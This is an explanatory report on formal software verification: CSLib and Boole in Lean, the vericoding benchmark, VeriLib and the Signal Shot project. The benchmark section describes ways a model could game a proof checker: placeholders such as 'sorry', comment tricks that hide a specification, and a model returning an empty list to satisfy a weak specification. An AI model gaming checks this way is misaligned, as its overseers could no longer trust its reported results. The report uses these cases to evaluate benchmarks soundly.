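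CSLib proves general facts about transition systems once, and every special case can use them. One special case is the finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. By a standard theorem, a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, can be converted into a deterministic one that accepts the same strings. The final proof in CSLib takes one line because Lean's `grind` tactic can already use the relevant facts about transition systems.

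Henson and Montesi also report that their treatment of System F, a small theoretical programming language, is about 45 per cent shorter than the Rocq version it follows. There is little to compare for other proofs, because 314 of the 338 declarations that used `grind` had done so from the start. The other 24 became 7.1 lines shorter on average when people added `grind`, but they presumably added it where it helped.

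The library can also express running time, which the sorting specification at the start left out. A function returns its result and a count, and the programmer inserts a "tick" wherever the count should go up. The white paper does this for merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. One theorem is that the output is an ordered permutation of the input. Another is that sorting a list of n elements takes at most n × log₂ n comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up, so eight numbers take at most 24.

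The second theorem is useful only if the ticks are in the right places. If the programmer forgot the tick before each comparison, the count would always be zero and the theorem would still be true. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that users can get the ticks wrong, and they plan to add more detailed models of a computer. They also note that the method can't show that no algorithm solves a problem faster than some limit.

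### From a Boole program to a Lean proof

The second pillar is for proofs about everyday code and centres on Boole, a language designed to look like textbook pseudocode. The plan is to translate Rust, Python or C++ into Boole, turn the Boole program into verification conditions, and prove these in Lean. Boogie plays a similar role in Dafny, but Boole specifications can use everything in CSLib and Mathlib.

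The white paper has a short example, a program that takes a whole number n and adds up numbers in a loop.

| Part of the program | What it does |
|---|---|
| `requires (n >= 0)` | States what the program assumes about its input |
| `sum := 0; i := 0` | Sets the starting values |
| `while (i < n)` | Repeats the loop as long as i is below n |
| `sum := sum + i; i := i + 1` | Adds i to the total, then moves to the next number |
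| `invariant` | Says that i ≤ n and i(i − 1)/2 = sum before and after every pass |
| `assert [sum_assert]` | Claims that sum = n(n − 1)/2 after the loop |
| `assert [neg_cond]` | Claims that i = n after the loop |
| `r := sum` | Returns the total |

With n = 3, the loop adds 0, 1 and 2, and the program returns 3. The command `#prove_vcs` produces four verification conditions:

1. **Start.** The invariant holds before the first pass. Both i and sum are 0, so this reduces to 0 ≤ n, which the program assumes.
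2. **Each pass.** If the invariant holds and i < n, it still holds after the pass. The new total is i(i − 1)/2 + i, which equals (i + 1)i/2, as the invariant requires for i + 1.
3. **Total.** When the loop stops, i is no longer below n, and the invariant says it is not above n. So i = n, and the invariant gives sum = n(n − 1)/2.
4. **Counter.** The same reasoning gives i = n.

A tactic called `smt` proves all four. It simplifies each condition and translates it for the SMT solver cvc5, which returns a proof. The tactic then rebuilds that proof step by step in Lean for the kernel to check, so users don't have to trust the solver, as with `bv_decide`.

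According to the white paper's caption, the program adds the first n positive integers. For n = 3, the result should be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but the program returns 3 and the proof confirms it. The program meets its formal specification but doesn't match its English description.

The four conditions also don't guarantee that the program returns the right value or that it terminates. None of them includes r, so the last line could return 0 and every proof would still succeed. If the loop body did nothing, the conditions would still hold, but the program would run forever for any positive n. A developer who wants either guarantee would have to state and prove it separately.

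Users must also trust the steps before the proof. Barrett and colleagues call the tool that generates the conditions a prototype and don't claim to have proved it correct. For programs in Rust or Python, users must trust the translation into Boole as well. The aim is to verify that translation too, so that users need to trust only Lean's kernel and a formal description of the original language. In May, Barrett still listed programs in realistic languages, larger programs and more work on Boole among the next steps. A working group of seven people from Amazon and several universities was developing Boole.

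### What the library contains

At launch, CSLib covered transition systems, ways of comparing programs, several kinds of automata, a linear logic and a few elementary sorting and searching algorithms. It also had theoretical languages such as the lambda calculus. The most recent detailed count is Ji's, from a version that uses Lean 4.29.0. It found 1,875 declarations that a proof could cite, and 801 theorems whose proofs visibly cite at least one of them:

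| Area | Theorems in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Languages | 301 |
| Foundations | 227 |
| Computability | 161 |
| Logics | 99 |
| Algorithms | 13 |

The count leaves out theorems that cite nothing else in CSLib, so the actual share of algorithms may be somewhat larger. Still, the library was strongest in the subjects Montesi and Henson research and weakest in algorithms, which most programmers would look for first.

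Interest grew quickly around the launch. CSLib had 193 stars on GitHub in mid-December 2025, according to Good First Issue's *leanprover/cslib*, and 367 four days after the launch, according to ecosyste.ms' *The Lean Computer Science Library (CSLib)*. The April 2026 copy of Reservoir's *cslib* lists only three dependent packages. The white paper refers readers to GitHub for the list of contributors and gives no total.

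The table compares the founders' goals with the latest public evidence. Those for the end of 2026 and 2027 are not yet overdue.

| Goal | Due | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release version 0.1 | January 2026 | Launched in February; registered as 0.1.0 by April |
| Formalize most of CLRS, a standard algorithms textbook | First milestone, no date | A few elementary algorithms at launch; 13 theorems in Ji's count |
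| Cover most models and logics in an undergraduate theory course | End of 2026 | Several automata models and a linear logic at launch |
| Verify a sizeable number of elementary algorithms in Boole | End of 2026 | Building a library of verified programs was still a next step in May |
| Contribute to an important discovery in computer science | End of 2027 | None found |
| Verify a sizeable real-world system from end to end | End of 2027 | None found |

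### Reviewing what agents write

AI agents could fill many of these gaps quickly, and Barrett and colleagues expect AI tools to "vastly accelerate" the library's growth. But their policy gives AI only an advisory role and requires a person to review every definition and proof before it enters CSLib. AI-written definitions may be wrong, they say, and AI-written proofs may be correct but impossible for people to understand.

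Rademaker's change of affiliation is a small example of the policy in practice. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, left four comments on the proposed documents. It flagged, for example, that he had updated the version number of the code of conduct but not the text. Barrett then asked why the table of contents was missing, accepted the explanation and approved the change, and Montesi merged it.

This won't work for contributions as large as Axiom's 16 million lines, which would take the five maintainers about nine years of full-time work if each read 200 lines an hour. Mathlib already has this problem. In *sloplib* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that most of Mathlib's maintainers seemed horrified at the idea of AI writing the library. He expected current tools to produce usable theories with badly written proofs, perhaps ten times longer than necessary.

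Bad style matters in a library because people have to maintain the code. In July 2025, Mathlib changed its definition of a relation, and Montesi's files would not compile with the new version until he accounted for the change. If agents had added three competing definitions of a transition system, each with its own theorems, every such change would require three repairs. People would also have to check which definition a theorem used before building on it.

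CSLib automates part of the review. Programs called linters check naming and style on every proposed change, and slower checks run once a week. Another test looks for facts that would make `grind` derive many useless consequences. These checks can keep up with the changes agents propose, but they can't determine whether a definition is right.

Members of the Mathlib community have suggested other remedies. Michael Rothgang proposed that contributors disclose their use of AI, because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes (*policy proposal*, Rothgang, 2025). Morrison, who also maintains part of CSLib, built an AI reviewer for Mathlib (*botbaki*, Morrison, 2026). Morrison and Johan Commelin also proposed "merely-true", a separate library for AI-written mathematics. It would accept anything proved, however repetitive or poorly documented (*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*,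 thequantummilkman).

CSLib could use a similar division without giving up its standards. Definitions and theorem statements need careful human review because other people will build on them. A proof that one Boole program meets its verification conditions needs much less review, since nobody has to reuse it and an agent can replace it if it breaks. The written policy requires manual review of both. If the maintainers keep this policy, the collection of verified programs they want by the end of 2026 can grow only as fast as they can review submissions.

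## The Beneficial AI Foundation and its vericoding benchmark

CSLib's founders want a large collection of verified programs, and how soon they get it depends partly on how often AI agents write such programs correctly. The Beneficial AI Foundation has tried to measure this in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine language models thousands of formal specifications and counted how often a model wrote both a program and a proof that the checker accepted. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. These rates date from September 2025 and are easy to misread.

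### The foundation's people and money

Max Tegmark co-founded the organization with Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University, according to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*. The founding date is slightly unclear because Cause IQ's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* gives 2023 as the year of formation but also shows a tax return for 2022. PlainCharity, which republishes US tax data, dates the tax exemption to March 2023. Tegmark is president and treasurer, but Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, based on the 2024 return, lists him as working two hours a week, so other people must do most of the organization's work.

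The foundation is easy to confuse with the Future of Life Institute and Beneficial AI Research. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on risks from AI. Its *Our people* page lists Tegmark as founder and chair and Chita-Tegmark as board secretary, but the institute has its own chief executive and staff. Steve Omohundro gave Beneficial AI Research as his affiliation when he wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark.

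| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0 | $1,865,000 | $125,000 |
| Expenses | $821 | $644,009 | $670,550 |
| Assets at the end of the year | $0 | $1,230,297 | $720,808 |

Cause IQ and Grantable took these figures from tax returns but do not name the donors. The 2024 return is a Form 990-PF, the form for private foundations. US law requires private foundations to disclose their large donors, so the complete returns should show who gave the $1.9 million in 2023.

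In 2024 the foundation spent about $360,000, more than half of its total spending, on two grants. Impala, another site that summarizes tax data, lists payments of $440,300 to the University of California at Berkeley and $314,200 to the Good Ventures Foundation, but gives no purpose for either. These totals are larger than the 2024 grants, so they must cover more than one year. Good Ventures normally gives money to charities, so the Beneficial AI Foundation may have been returning part of a grant.

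That left about $310,000 in 2024 for everything else. In an undated advertisement, the Beneficial AI Foundation offered researchers $70,000 to $180,000 a year, so $310,000 would have paid for two to four. By May 2025 the upper limit was $250,000, according to *Lean + AI Safety at the Beneficial AI Foundation* (Singh, 2025).

The foundation seems to have grown quickly after that. The vericoding paper lists 13 authors, eight of them affiliated with the foundation. These include Shaowei Lin, who had helped Atlas Computing plan its specification tools, and Quinn Dougherty, who in 2021 had doubted that proof tools could do much to prevent a catastrophe. Even at the lowest advertised salary, eight full-time researchers would cost $560,000 a year, so the foundation must have either raised more money in 2025 or relied on part-time staff. By 2026 it was also paying for outside work on Signal, according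 to *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a post by Runtime Verification, which hopes to take part in it.

### DafnyBench: finding the missing hints

Tegmark and his colleagues began with an easier task. Their 2024 benchmark, DafnyBench, contains more than 750 Dafny programs with about 53,000 lines in total, according to FQxI's *Open-Source Tool Using AI to Check Code from Max Tegmark and colleagues* (2024). Each program comes with its specification, and the model has to supply the missing hints that Dafny needs to complete the proof.

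A typical hint is a loop invariant, such as the claim that a running total equals the sum of the numbers read so far. Dafny can usually check this claim easily but may not infer it on its own.

The best model in June 2024, Claude 3 Opus, completed 68 per cent of the programs. When Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with the original prompts, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, completed 89 per cent, and 96 per cent of the programs were solved by at least one model. Tegmark told an audience in November 2025 that the success rate had gone from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, but this compares one model with the combined results of several. Comparing 68 with 89 per cent is fairer, though it still slightly overstates the progress because the newer models were allowed answers twice as long. Progress was still fast, since the best model's failure rate fell by about two thirds.

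Vericoding is harder than DafnyBench's task because the model receives no program. In DafnyBench, the code is fixed and already known to be verifiable. A vericoding model has to choose an algorithm, write it and find hints for its own code, but it can pick a slower algorithm that is easier to prove correct.

Bursuc and colleagues also turned DafnyBench into 443 vericoding tasks by deleting the code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67 per cent of them, compared with 89 per cent when it had the code. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the model had ten attempts at the original task and five at the new one, and the researchers had split the larger files. The researchers found that models produced implementations easily and usually got stuck on the proofs.

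### Where the specifications came from

The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. After the researchers compiled them and checked their quality, 10,868 remained for the experiments. They also published the rejected specifications so others can study how to repair them.

| Source | Original material | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
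|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVAPPS | Python exercises with Lean specifications | None | None | 4,006 |
| APPS | Python programming problems | 677 | 536 | 676 |
| NumPy | Documentation of a Python library for numerical work | 661 | 639 | 662 |
| DafnyBench | Dafny programs | 443 | 440 | 440 |
| Verified Cogen | Rust programs with Verus specifications | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| HumanEval | Short Python exercises | 162 | 161 | 161 |
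| Verina | Lean programming problems | 157 | 156 | 189 |
| BigNum | Arithmetic with very large numbers | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| **Total after checks** | | **2,334** | **2,166** | **6,368** |

Where a source already had formal specifications, the researchers deleted the code and proofs and left holes for a model to fill. The Python problems and the NumPy documentation had only descriptions in words, and language models did much of the work of turning these into formal specifications. The researchers wrote BigNum themselves because cryptographic software needs big-number arithmetic.

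Language models then translated most of the specifications into the other two languages. If a translation did not compile, the model received the error messages and tried again. A second model compared each translation with the original to catch cases where a demanding requirement had become one that any program would meet. The researchers also read a random sample.

Because of the translations, the benchmark has far fewer distinct problems than its size suggests. If each problem is counted once across all languages, at most about 6,400 remain after the checks, and nearly two thirds of those come from FVAPPS. Many of the rest resemble one another. The researchers' software marked 42 per cent of the Dafny tasks from DafnyBench as near-duplicates, and 98 per cent of those from BigNum, which consists of 13 functions in 62 combinations.

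### A sample task: adding two strings of bits

The first BigNum task is to add two numbers written as lists of zeros and ones, with the smallest place first. In this notation 3 is 1, 1 and 4 is 0, 0, 1. The specification has three parts:

- A list is valid if every element is 0 or 1.
- The value of an empty list is 0. The value of any other list is its first element plus twice the value of the rest.
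- If both inputs are valid, the output must be valid, and its value must be the sum of the two input values.

The model receives this in formal notation, with one hole for the function and another for the proof. (In Dafny and Verus, the proof hints go inside the code.)

One solution uses the method children learn at school. To add 3 and 1, the program adds the first bits, 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds the carry to the second bit of 3, again writes 0 and carries 1, and writes that 1 as the last bit. The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4.

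The proof has to deal with the carry, which the specification never mentions. Let a and b be the first bits and c the carry coming in. The program writes a bit r and passes on a new carry c′, chosen so that a + b + c = r + 2c′. Let A′ and B′ be the values of the remaining bits. By induction, we can assume that the program adds these correctly, so that the rest of the output has the value A′ + B′ + c′. The whole output then has the value

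> r + 2(A′ + B′ + c′) = (r + 2c′) + 2A′ + 2B′ = a + b + c + 2A′ + 2B′,

which is the sum of the two inputs and the incoming carry. The first carry is 0, so the specification holds.

A shortcut is to convert both lists into ordinary numbers, add those and convert the result back, but how well this works for the same specification depends on the language. In Lean, the model can do the first conversion by calling the function in the specification that computes a list's value. In Dafny, the researchers marked that function as "ghost", so only specifications and proofs can use it and the model would have to write its own conversion. In Verus, the shortcut fails because running Rust code normally uses fixed-size numbers, which a long enough list would overflow.

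At least one model solved 48 per cent of the BigNum tasks in Dafny, 13 per cent in Lean and 5 per cent in Verus.

### Five attempts and a search for cheating

Every task went through the same steps:

1. A script sent the model the file and asked for text to fill each hole.
2. It searched the answer for known ways of cheating.
3. It put the answer into the original file and ran Dafny, Verus or Lean on it.
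4. If the answer failed either test, the script returned the error messages and the model tried again.

A model had five attempts, or ten for BigNum, and could change its program as well as its proof. All the attempts were part of one conversation, so a model that began with a bad idea could not start again in a new one. The researchers gave the models no extra training and did not tune the prompts much.

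The simplest way to cheat is to leave a placeholder, such as `sorry` in Lean or `assume(false)` in Verus, and the script rejected both. A model could also cheat by weakening the specification until any program met it, but here models could fill only the holes. The researchers also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one hole and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model tried this.

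The models received no description of the task in words. For the Verina problems, Bursuc and colleagues also tested adding one, which made no significant difference and, if anything, made the results slightly worse. This makes sense because the checker compares the program only with the formal specification, so a description can help the model find an algorithm but can't change what counts as correct.

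### Why the three rates don't rank the languages

The headline rates don't support the conclusion that Dafny suits AI three times as well as Lean, partly because of how the researchers calculated them.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

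The first row shows the result of running all nine models on every task and keeping any answer that passed. This method is legitimate because a checker can identify the good answers. The second row is more relevant to a user with one model.

The 27 per cent rate for Lean also leaves out FVAPPS, which supplied 4,006 of the 6,368 Lean tasks. The researchers reported its success rate of 42 per cent separately because its specifications are weaker. Including FVAPPS would raise the Lean rate to about 36 per cent. But a quarter of the tasks counted in the 27 per cent are NumPy problems written for an early version of `mvcgen`, a feature that the models had hardly seen in training. The models solved only 8 per cent of these problems. Without the NumPy problems, the Lean rate would be 33 per cent.

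Tasks with the same name can differ between languages. At least one model solved 93 per cent of the HumanEval exercises in Dafny but only 8 per cent in Lean. A language model translated the Dafny specifications from Python, while the Lean ones came from another benchmark, CLEVER, whose specifications are designed not to give away the algorithm. One CLEVER specification describes a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four, but in a form that Lean cannot run as a program. GPT-5 solved it by writing a function that stores the last four numbers, then proving by induction that all four are always correct.

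Verus also requires programmers to prove that Rust's fixed-size integers never overflow, while Dafny's integers have no size limit. Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have been trained on less of it. In Lean, the models got feedback only after each complete attempt, so they lacked the feedback after every tactic that de Moura says gives Lean an advantage over solvers.

A success also means something slightly different in each language, since only Lean checks proofs with a small kernel. A developer choosing between the languages would learn more from an experiment that carefully matched specifications across the languages and let each model use the language's normal tools.

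### Specifications that were too weak

One of the CLEVER tasks is to sort a list and remove duplicates, so that 3, 3, 1 becomes 1, 3. Its specification requires the output to be in order and adds a second condition:

> x is in the output exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the output.

A model satisfied the condition with a program that always returns the empty list. No x is in the empty list or occurs once in it, so both halves of the condition are false for every x. The two halves therefore agree, and the proof is valid. The author should have written two separate conditions, that the output contains the same values as the input and that no value occurs twice. The file includes an example with the right answer, and comparing the program's output with it would have exposed the mistake.

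Other specifications were incomplete from the start. A NumPy task about convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers, requires only that the output have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length would pass. Another task's Dafny original named a function for splitting text into lines but didn't define it. The model translating the task into Verus filled the gap with a function that always returns the word "dummy".

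To see how common such problems were, Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful answers for each language and source. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations, so in roughly a quarter of these answers the model had solved a different problem from the one intended. The sample had at most 125 answers, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower. Weak specifications are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole, because they are easier to satisfy and the sample covers only successes.

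The researchers don't regard these answers as cheating, because each program does meet its specification. That is reasonable for a test of whether models can write proofs, but it means the 82 per cent for Dafny doesn't measure how many programs do what their users want.

Some faults make tasks harder instead. In 49 of the 62 Lean tasks from BigNum, a definition that the model cannot edit is only a placeholder, which makes it difficult to prove anything about the function. The researchers also flagged 150 of the 440 Verus tasks from DafnyBench for problems with types that exist only in specifications. Models may have failed some tasks because of these faults, so their true ability could be above or below the published rates.

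FVAPPS tasks come with a further safeguard, unit tests that check a program's output against known answers. The researchers did not run these tests in this experiment, so the 42 per cent figure does not reflect them. Dougherty, who created FVAPPS with Ronak Mehta, later wrote in his newsletter, *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, that passing them is "like the hardest part of the benchmark".

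### Familiar problems and short programs

Bursuc and colleagues describe 6,174 of their tasks as new and unseen. The formal specifications are new, but most of the underlying problems are not. APPS and HumanEval have been public since 2021, and models have almost certainly been trained on many Python solutions to their problems. The risk of contamination is greater for DafnyBench because many of its programs came from GitHub, so a model's training data could have included the complete proof.

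The results give mixed evidence about how much seeing solutions in training helped. In Verus, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 63 per cent of the tasks from Verified Cogen, which were originally written in Verus, but only 25 per cent overall. Memorized solutions would produce this pattern. But the model also did best on Verified Cogen in Dafny, solving 91 per cent, even though those specifications were new translations, so the tasks may simply be easy. On the Dafny tasks from DafnyBench, its success rate was almost exactly its average, so seeing the proofs in training doesn't seem to have helped much there.

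The small size of the programs limits the benchmark more. Bursuc and colleagues say the tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines, and most require a single function. Almost no task requires proving that many functions together preserve the same facts, which took most of the effort in verifying seL4. A few FVAPPS tasks come closer. One requires writing two functions on a heap (a structure that gives quick access to its smallest or largest element) and proving that removing the elements one by one gives a sorted list.

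Success rates also fell as the models' answers became longer, while the length of the specification made little difference. The fall may be partly because harder problems need longer answers. But these results do not support expecting a success rate of 82 per cent on programs of several thousand lines.

### What is known since September 2025

Theodore Ehrenborg, one of the paper's main authors, presented a second benchmark in an online seminar in March 2026. According to *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026), it uses functions from curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library in real use, and people checked every specification by hand. This avoids the first benchmark's doubtful specifications and artificial problems. Some of the functions take a human expert days to verify.

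In preliminary tests, GPT-5-mini reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs, or 26 per cent, after solving less than 6 per cent of the Lean tasks in the first benchmark. In the new tests, the code already existed and people had already proved it correct, so the model only had to find a proof, as in DafnyBench. Ehrenborg also used different software to run the model. The model did better even though code from a working library should be harder, which suggests that how researchers set up a test can matter as much as the difficulty of the programs.

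GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so neither benchmark shows what the models of 2026 can do. Some individual projects have succeeded on a larger scale. Claude's verified version of zlib is far longer than anything in the vericoding benchmark. June 2026 slides from Lean describe a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for blockchains. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that prevents unsafe uses of memory. The proof took 27 working days with AI assistance, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That would make the work about four or five times faster, but nobody also did it without AI to check the estimate.

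Successes like these show what is possible but not how often such projects succeed, because nobody reports how many similar ones failed. Announcements by AI companies have the same gap, and the companies also choose which results to announce. Moreover, the very large proofs from Axiom and Anthropic are about mathematics, where models have far more material to learn from.

The foundation or anyone else could fill this gap cheaply by running a 2026 model on a random sample of 100 tasks and having a person read the successful answers for weak specifications. The original experiments cost about $25,000, but Bursuc and colleagues point out that a random sample of that size is enough to detect large differences between models. If a company tested its own model, an outsider should choose the tasks and keep the proofs out of the model's training data.

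### Tools for sharing the work

A verification project for a real library may cover hundreds of functions and involve people who don't know one another. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark and five colleagues, April 2026) presents the tools that the foundation is building for such projects. The main one is VeriLib, a website and toolkit for planning a project, dividing up the work and showing what has been proved.

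VeriLib addresses the problem of unfinished proofs that go unnoticed. If function A calls function B, someone can prove A correct by relying on B's specification while the proof of B still contains a `sorry`. In a project with hundreds of functions and several languages, it is easy to lose track of such gaps.

The foundation therefore wrote a set of small programs called probes. One reads Rust code and lists which functions call which. Two others read Verus and Lean projects and record the specifications, the state of each proof and any placeholders. A fourth uses the output of Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean, to match every Rust function with its Lean version. A final step merges their output into one map, where a reader could follow the call from A to B and find the missing proof.

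VeriLib also has "trust pages" for finished or partly finished projects. Besides reporting that a program is verified, each page is supposed to list every unproved assumption and the reason for it. By April there were four, including one for lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. A map of which lean-zip functions have specifications could have shown readers that nobody had specified the archive reader, where Gopinathan found a bug by random testing. It could not have revealed the overflow in Lean's runtime, which is outside the program, or a specification that is too weak.

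The foundation plans projects with a "blueprint", a document that sets out the definitions and theorems in order and links each to its Lean code. Mathematicians have used blueprints for years to divide large proofs among volunteers. Emilio Jesús Gallego Arias of the Lean FRO helped the foundation adapt the format.

The foundation has also published a collection of "skills", which are written instructions for AI agents that draft specifications or look for proofs. For now, though, people write the specifications in its projects. Agents can write the proofs, which people then read to make sure that others can maintain them. This is more cautious than the benchmark might suggest, since language models wrote or translated most of its specifications, and some of those were poor.

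| Output | State |
|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark | Published in September 2025 under an open licence, with tasks, results and scripts |
| Benchmark from curve25519-dalek | Presented in March 2026 with preliminary results |
| VeriLib and its trust pages | Online by April 2026 |
| Probes | Presented in April 2026 |
| Skills for AI agents | Published on GitHub by April 2026 |

These tools would be useful even if AI companies soon overtake everything in the benchmark, because more proofs mean more assumptions to track. Their value depends on whether projects outside the foundation adopt them. Tegmark's slides list 16 collaborators, from Microsoft, Google, Galois, CSLib and several universities, but give no usage figures. Several slides about Signal's code end with an appeal for help filling in specifications and proofs.

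## Proving deployed cryptographic code correct

The Signal code in Tegmark's slides is part of Signal Shot, a public challenge to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. More than 100 million people use Signal, according to de Moura. Its programmers wrote the code to be fast, and nobody verifying it can replace an algorithm with a slower one that is easier to prove correct, as models could in the vericoding benchmark.

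### What Signal Shot sets out to prove

Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO run the challenge jointly, according to Lean's June 2026 slides, which give Rolfe Schmidt as Signal's representative. The foundation and the FRO announced it on Monday 20 April 2026 at a workshop they had organized in Paris, as the verification company Cryspen reported in Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026). De Moura gives the date as 21 April. Cryspen also describes the goal as verifying the Signal app, but the plan in Tegmark's slides is narrower:

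| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| 1A | Describe Signal's protocols and their possible attackers in Lean, and prove security properties |
| 1B | Translate functions from Signal's Rust libraries into Lean and prove that they compute the right results |
| 2 | Connect the protocols with the functions |
| 3A | Cover the management of sessions between users |
| 3B | Cover the protocols in combination |

Stages 1A and 1B can be done separately, but neither is enough alone. A proof about a protocol might show that an eavesdropper cannot learn the key two people agree on, provided both phones follow the protocol. A proof about a function might show that a phone multiplies correctly. Only stage 2 can establish that the phone multiplies the numbers the protocol requires.

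Some of Signal's protocols had already been formally analysed. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen helped analyse and improve PQXDH, the protocol that sets up the first shared key. Cryspen later worked on the design and implementation of SPQR, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. Signal Shot is more ambitious because it aims to link protocols and code in one proof assistant.

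The foundation organizes the work, builds the planning tools and, according to Runtime Verification, pays for proofs. The amount is not public. The Lean FRO mainly contributes Lean itself. In *Why Lean?*, slides from three weeks before the launch, de Moura (2026) argued that a new framework called SymM was necessary because verifying something as large as Signal would otherwise be "slow and painful". SymM helps tactics handle thousands of verification conditions quickly. The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 still lists Aeneas, the translator that Signal Shot depends on, as a future user of SymM, but doesn't mention Signal Shot.

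There is no public evidence that any stage is complete. The Lean FRO's timeline lists the announcement in April but no result by September. By the launch, the foundation had published a blueprint for PQXDH and maps of the functions in two of Signal's libraries, but many specifications and proofs were still missing. De Moura predicted that Signal Shot would be to software what the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project begun in 2020, was to mathematics. That project had a fixed theorem to prove, whereas Signal's programmers can change their code while others are still verifying it.

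### From Rust code to a checked proof

A proof about a Rust function takes five steps:

1. A programmer writes the function in Rust, usually with no thought of verification.
2. A program called Charon takes the function from the Rust compiler in an intermediate form, and Aeneas translates that form into a Lean function.
3. A person writes a specification in Lean, using ordinary mathematics.
4. A person or an AI agent proves that the Lean function meets the specification.
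5. Lean's kernel checks the proof.

Aeneas, which dates from 2022, relies on a rule that Rust's compiler enforces: while one part of a program has permission to change a piece of data, no other part can use that data. Aeneas can therefore replace a function that changes a number in memory with one that takes the old number and returns the new one. The Lean version has no memory addresses, so someone writing a proof does not have to prove that two names refer to different places.

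Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that in the translated code, each operation that might fail, such as an addition whose result could be too large, returns either a value or an error. Proving a function correct requires showing that it never reaches an error.

Aeneas has limited support for Rust code marked "unsafe", where the compiler suspends some of its checks, and none for concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at once. People have to describe functions that use these features in Lean by hand. This matters little for arithmetic but could become a serious obstacle in the later stages of Signal Shot if the code that manages conversations uses them.

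Microsoft has used this approach to verify 16,700 lines of Rust in SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, including both deployed and experimental code.

### Adding two numbers modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19

The foundation has done most of its published work on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for signatures, key agreement and anonymous credentials. The library calculates with points on an elliptic curve, and the coordinates of those points are whole numbers modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. "Modulo p" means only the remainder after division by p matters, so if p were 7, then 5 + 4 would be 2.

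In mathematics, this addition needs no more explanation than that. On a processor it does, because the numbers have up to 255 bits and a machine word has 64. The library therefore splits each number into five parts, called limbs, and stores each limb in its own word:

> a = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

A limb normally needs 51 bits, which leaves 13 bits of its word empty. To add a and b quickly, a program can add a₀ to b₀, a₁ to b₁ and so on, and let the sums extend into the empty bits instead of carrying from one limb to the next. Two limbs below 2⁵¹ have a sum below 2⁵², which fits. But a program that keeps doubling a number this way can overflow a word at the fourteenth doubling. By default, an optimized Rust program then silently drops the highest bit, and the answer is wrong.

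A specification for this addition therefore has to include sizes as well as values. It could read:

- **Assumption:** every limb of a and b is below 2⁵³.
- **Guarantee:** the function finishes without an error, every limb of the result is below 2⁵⁴, and the value of the result is a + b.

The proof first shows that none of the five additions can overflow, because each sum is below 2⁵³ + 2⁵³ = 2⁵⁴, which is less than 2⁶⁴. It then shows that the values are correct by collecting the terms with the same power of two. If the programmer wrote the additions as a loop, the proof also has to show that the loop ends, that it never accesses a sixth limb, and that each pass changes only its own limb.

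The proof of every function that calls this addition must show that the function's own limbs are below 2⁵³. Aeneas's Lean library stores each proved specification so that later proofs can use it without analyzing the function's code again. Ho and colleagues also provide tactics that go through a function one operation at a time and prove most of the resulting inequalities automatically.

The program eventually has to carry between limbs. Tegmark's slides include a specification for a function that does this. It requires that, for any input, each limb of the output is bounded, the whole output is bounded, and the output equals the input modulo p.

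The carrying can work as follows. The program keeps the lowest 51 bits of each limb and adds the rest, which is at most 2¹³ − 1, to the next limb. The last limb has no next limb. Its carry, c, stands for c × 2²⁵⁵, and because 2²⁵⁵ = p + 19, the program can add 19c to the first limb instead. This changes the total by exactly c × p, so the remainder stays the same. The first limb is now at most

> (2⁵¹ − 1) + 19 × (2¹³ − 1),

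which is far below 2⁶⁴. No input can cause an overflow, and the specification needs no assumption.

The result can still differ from the textbook answer. Suppose a program adds 1 to p − 1. The answer should be 0, but the limbs contain p. Each limb fits in 51 bits, so nothing carries and the result is not reduced to 0. This is harmless as long as later functions treat p and 0 as the same number, but a function that compares two keys has to convert both to a standard form first. Nobody could prove a specification that required an output below p, because the code does not always produce one.

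Longer functions raise the same difficulties many times. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) examines seven Rust programs that Aeneas had translated, all built from ordinary loops, arrays and fixed-size integers. One program remained unproved.

### How much of curve25519-dalek has a proof

The foundation has two projects on the library, one using Verus and one using Lean. The Verus specifications and proofs are in the Rust files next to the code, while the Lean ones are in a separate project and refer to the code that Aeneas produced.

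| Project | Public evidence | Who wrote the proofs |
|---|---|---|
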